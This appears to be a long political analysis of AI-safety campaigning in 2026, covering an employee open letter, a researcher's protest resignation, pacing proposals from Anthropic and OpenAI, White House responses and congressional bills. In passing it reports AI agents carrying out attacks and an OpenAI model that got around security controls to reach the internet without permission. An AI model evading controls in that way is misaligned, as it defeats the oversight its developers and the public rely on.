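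The letter had 1,171 signatories at first and later more than 1,300. They included Amodei, four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned slowdown to a panicked one. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at a rival, signed to help establish common knowledge. ControlAI publishes its lists of British politicians for the same reason.

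The letter appealed to people partly because it left out extinction, so they could support it without endorsing any particular view of the risk. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz said he would have been more explicit, but he thought the text was about as strong as it could be without losing signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Altman said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

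Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, was much blunter. On 8 September he resigned in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

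Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). He said present models pose relatively little risk, but he worried about later systems that could improve themselves. Hubinger did not resign. Anthropic said it would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with other companies on the pace of releases (The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*).

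The political reaction was broader than after earlier statements by AI company staff and included legislators who rarely discuss AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Comparing the letter with the resignation therefore gives a rough test of whether candour helps. The letter had many signatories, including some of the most senior people in the industry, while Coxon was a junior researcher who explicitly mentioned extinction. This supports Soares's view that officials respond better to direct warnings. But a young man giving up his job is also a better news story than a petition, and by the time he resigned, the midterm elections were about six weeks closer and more reports of misbehaving agents had come out.

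### What Amodei and Altman proposed

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
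2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this because rivals who agree to hold back a product can run into legal trouble.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted the companies to begin before Congress acted because he expected legislation to take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

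Several outlets misreported the news in Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model, the first and longest stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Common Dreams (2026) wrongly reported that the company was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". Anthropic continued other research and kept selling its existing models, and in the same essay Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development.

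Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It promised not to use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, so that people can study each model before it helps design its successor.

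That waiting period is one of five principles he proposed for a federal law. The others include risk assessments, mandatory testing by the government or evaluators it licenses, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that ends human control.

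They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies already calculate it, but they would have to test their models on the same text to compare them fairly. Perplexity also does not show whether a model tries to deceive the people supervising it. OpenAI wants to judge that separately, by making the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

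Neither company is asking for what Soares or Sanders wants. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because China might carry on, but never says whether he would want one if China joined. The omission matters for candour because a legislator who is told that a pause is infeasible may not realise that the speaker would also oppose a feasible one.

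### The government's response

A reporter asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about what would happen if the United States did not "win AI". The reporters Sanger and Volz describe his attitude as a constraint on everyone below him. Some officials wanted to do more about safety but did not want to cross him. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, said that technology executives who disliked a new policy would call the president, and the policy would then be changed or dropped.

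| Date (2026) | Response | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Trump orders a system for companies to submit new frontier models for a 30-day safety review | No; companies take part voluntarily, and open-source models are exempt |
| 9–11 September | Legislators call for a special session, a new regulator and inquiries | No; an inquiry can expose misconduct but cannot set rules |
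| 23 September | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council | No |
| 25 September | Washington announces a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China | No; it provides for talks, not limits |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | No; nobody can enforce it in court |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" | No; the appointment puts no duty on companies |
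| 2 December | Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" in the Senate | No, but the bill he is promoting would |

The accord was the most specific of the administration's steps. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The signatories decide most of what these promises require, so the Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes the accord more accurately than Trump's phrase "morally binding". A company that breaks its promise does risk embarrassment, which may matter if it sells shares to the public.

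Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September. Two weeks later his government announced a regular exchange with China on superintelligence, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The insiders' warnings may have helped, since Senator Chris Van Hollen had called for such talks the day after Coxon resigned. But the two presidents had already planned to meet that month, and governments often discuss things they don't intend to limit. Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to run the new force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). That choice will not reassure people who fear that security agencies will take charge of AI.

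China's official press was hostile to Amodei's plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's position made this criticism easy to make. He eventually wants an agreement with China, but he wants to deny it advanced chips until then, because he thinks a slowdown would be dangerous if China used it to catch up. To Beijing, the proposal looks like an American company asking China to stay behind, which is a poor basis for the trust the two countries need before both will hold back.

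### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress responded quickly to Coxon's posts. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Democratic Representative Ro Khanna proposed a regulator like those for aviation and nuclear power, along with switches to shut down dangerous systems. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Democrats discussed a new House committee on AI, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed a moratorium on state AI laws the year before, called the warning "scary stuff" on television, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

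Yet legislators had drafted most of the important proposals before Coxon spoke out. In July, six House members from both parties introduced a bill to require the developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, told Reuters that month that he had been working on a bill about catastrophic risks "for quite a while". He was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, who wanted to require companies to test their models with government experts. Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence on 4 September, four days before the resignation. The warning later brought these bills attention and some new supporters.

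By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, including some meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 18 November, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed the main ones, all still proposals. Most were more modest than a slowdown, covering incident reports, risk management and emergency shutdown, and one would override state laws. Only the Sanders–Casar bill was much more ambitious. According to Common Dreams, it would outlaw superintelligence and suspend other advanced AI development until the government had written new safety rules.

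Sanders returned to the subject in the Senate on 2 December, saying that AI threatened "the very future existence of the human race" and that Congress was letting companies develop it without basic safeguards. He conceded that his critics might be right and that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, because unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto the bill and many Democrats have not endorsed a ban.

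Ordinary reasons explain why the alarm produced no law in three months. The House was in recess when Coxon resigned, members had little time in session before the elections, and no single committee is responsible for AI. Major laws usually take longer than three months, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the warnings failed.

A hastily passed law could also be a bad one. The same LessWrong post describes draft rules for the evaluators that the government would license to test AI. Some drafts would admit only for-profit organisations, restrict the hiring of people who had recently worked at AI companies, or forbid money from funders linked to those companies. According to the post, such conditions might exclude several experienced testers, including METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to study its internal data. These conditions may never appear in a bill, since the author only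 heard about them from people involved in the drafting. But they show how a legislator trying to keep evaluators independent could easily shut out most of the people who know how to do the work.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The backlash began within days. In one of the angriest responses, the newsletter Dossier accuses Amodei and his allies of "gunning for the creation of an AI cartel" through rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. It argues that companies which raced ahead now mean to "pull the ladder up behind them". It also reports that Vice President Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" for protecting them.

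Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* supports the charge with the history of the American meat industry. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified readers in 1906, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. But the big Chicago meatpackers had favoured federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell in Europe. They made sure taxpayers paid for the inspectors, while the other compliance costs fell hardest on their smaller rivals.

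This example shows that companies can profit from a public alarm, but that is a poor argument against inspecting meat, because a rule can favour big firms and also protect the public. The useful question is whether a particular rule restricts competitors more than safety requires.

Some of Amodei's proposals do well by that standard. A company trying to escape stricter rules would want one weak federal law that overrides the states. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. His waiting period would apply to companies that build frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to build. Other proposals are more convenient for Anthropic. He wants the government to stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models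 without permission, which would protect both national security and Anthropic's business.

Critics also question the independence of people who raise the alarm. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning about AI. These links should be disclosed, especially if the same groups may end up inspecting the company. They give much less reason to doubt Soares or Sanders, who want to ban the product that Anthropic is trying to build.

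David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's posts, so he had clearly planned the publicity. People who resign in protest often do, and it isn't evidence that he disbelieved what he wrote.

### Who would check the regulators?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised a different objection to Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. Le Pogam regards the regulator as the plan's "single point of failure".

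He has a point. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could extend the waiting period beyond 90 days. An administration that wanted to punish a company could keep extending it, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that some officials would be tempted. The agency could also be lenient with a company whose owner was friendly with the president.

But this power is less dangerous than owning a superintelligence, because a regulator that can delay a model cannot use it. Legislators could also require the agency to explain its decisions, and could let companies appeal to a court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. Amodei's plan already spreads some of the authority among outside evaluators, state governments and the courts. Without a regulator, a few chief executives would decide whether to go ahead, and the public has no way to align them either. Le Pogam's objection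 is therefore a better reason to write the law carefully than to have no law.

### Did the campaign wake its opponents?

Dossier claims that the "doomers" had met "remarkably little resistance" until their September campaign backfired and "awakened a sleeping giant". As evidence, it lists people who spoke against a slowdown, including Trump, Vance, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of Nvidia and Palantir.

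Opponents of AI regulation were already active before the September campaign. During 2025, Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety, the White House adopted a plan to win the race for AI, Trump ordered an attack on state AI laws, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped launch a network to fight regulation. The campaign pushed these opponents to respond to the extinction claim itself, which most of them had previously been able to ignore. This may have done some harm, because Trump told reporters that he had no such concerns and may now find it harder to change his mind. But several Republicans in Congress expressed alarm the same week, despite his example.

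### The critics on the left

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought the executives' motives mattered less than the effect of their words. She called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harm AI already does. The warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also suspected the same people would profit from both AI and investment in making it safe.

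Experiments have found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but legislators have limited time and may well neglect those harms. The profit claim is harder to assess. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests the announcement helped the share price. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, though scornful of the announcement, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day for an unrelated reason. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm in September, so the earlier warnings don't seem to have enriched the executives.

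Some scientists object to the warning itself. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that predictions of extinction aren't (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus capable of killing everyone, because so many steps of the laboratory work can go wrong. Hubinger's 10% is only a personal judgement, but parts of the argument are testable, including whether models deceive their testers, break out of restricted environments or speed up AI research. Legislators can reasonably act on the results of such tests without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

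### Why Congress listened in September

Hubinger had said much the same thing in 2022, and hardly anyone noticed. According to a Washington Post article summarised in Reporter.gr's *AI*, he was then three years out of university and working at a little-known nonprofit. In a talk that year, he predicted that an AI would kill people once it believed it could. When tens of millions of people saw his post in September 2026, he was leading a team at a company about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. By then, AI had also become far more capable and visibly less obedient.

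His new position cannot be the whole explanation. Cruz said that Coxon's posts reminded him of a 2025 interview in which he asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk answered 10–20%. Musk was a far more prominent insider than Coxon, and his estimate was at least as high as Hubinger's. Yet Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI that same year. Something other than an insider's word must have made him more receptive by 2026, most likely the summer's attacks by AI agents.

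The attacks alone were not enough either. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, but according to Sanger and Volz, many legislators still thought of AI mainly as a dispute about data centres until the week of the resignation. Coxon and Hubinger told them what the incidents might lead to. A policy adviser quoted by the Hindustan Times said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before.

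That is surprising after so much lobbying. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on extinction risk, though by May 2026 it had met only 18 of the 535 members themselves. Other campaigners tried to persuade the public. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who appeared with Sanders in a popular video about superhuman AI, was part of an effort that also paid for social media posts and trained online creators. A group called Humans First appealed to the right. More than 60 of Trump's supporters signed its letter asking him to examine and approve powerful models before release, though some of his allies suspected the group was a front for rich donors (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*). Trump later created his review system but made it voluntary.

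This earlier work probably had more influence on what legislators proposed than on when they became alarmed. Before Coxon resigned, Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares and introduced a ban like the one they wanted. Representative Ted Lieu could answer Coxon within a day by pointing to an existing kill switch bill. Without years of advocacy, Congress might have been just as frightened in September but would have had fewer detailed proposals to consider. Those proposals would probably have attracted much less notice without the attacks and the resignation. The reaction seems to have needed all three, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

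### Delays without a law

A warning can change what developers do even if no law follows. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work, to their own disadvantage. Such a change in conduct is a step between attention and lower risk, and the September hearings and speeches never reached it.

The warnings had less to do with OpenAI's delay. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September because one of them had got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The warnings are more likely to have influenced Anthropic's delay, which Amodei says was not caused by an incident. He had signed the employees' letter in July, and one of his researchers had since resigned in public while another agreed with the criticism. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. Amodei has said he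 asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, because those companies then take more interest in the practices. A chief executive who believes safety practices affect recruitment would have reason to listen when his staff are frightened. But Anthropic also needed to protect a very valuable model from thieves, and it might have delayed for that reason alone.

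Outsiders can't fully check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus could have led to legal trouble. Part of what Amodei announced five weeks later had therefore already been disclosed.

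The promised evaluators could eventually provide a better check. So far, Mowshowitz writes, neither company has given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and follows another in practice, which is a bad sign for a federal law based on similar documents.

Voluntary delays also do little to hold back rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a competitor can use those weeks to catch up or pull ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. Publishing a delay gives rivals some evidence that they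 would not be the only ones holding back, but only a rule that covers all of them would remove the fear of falling behind.

Six weeks is also short given how much AI development has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If that pace continued, a company that stopped entirely for six weeks would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.
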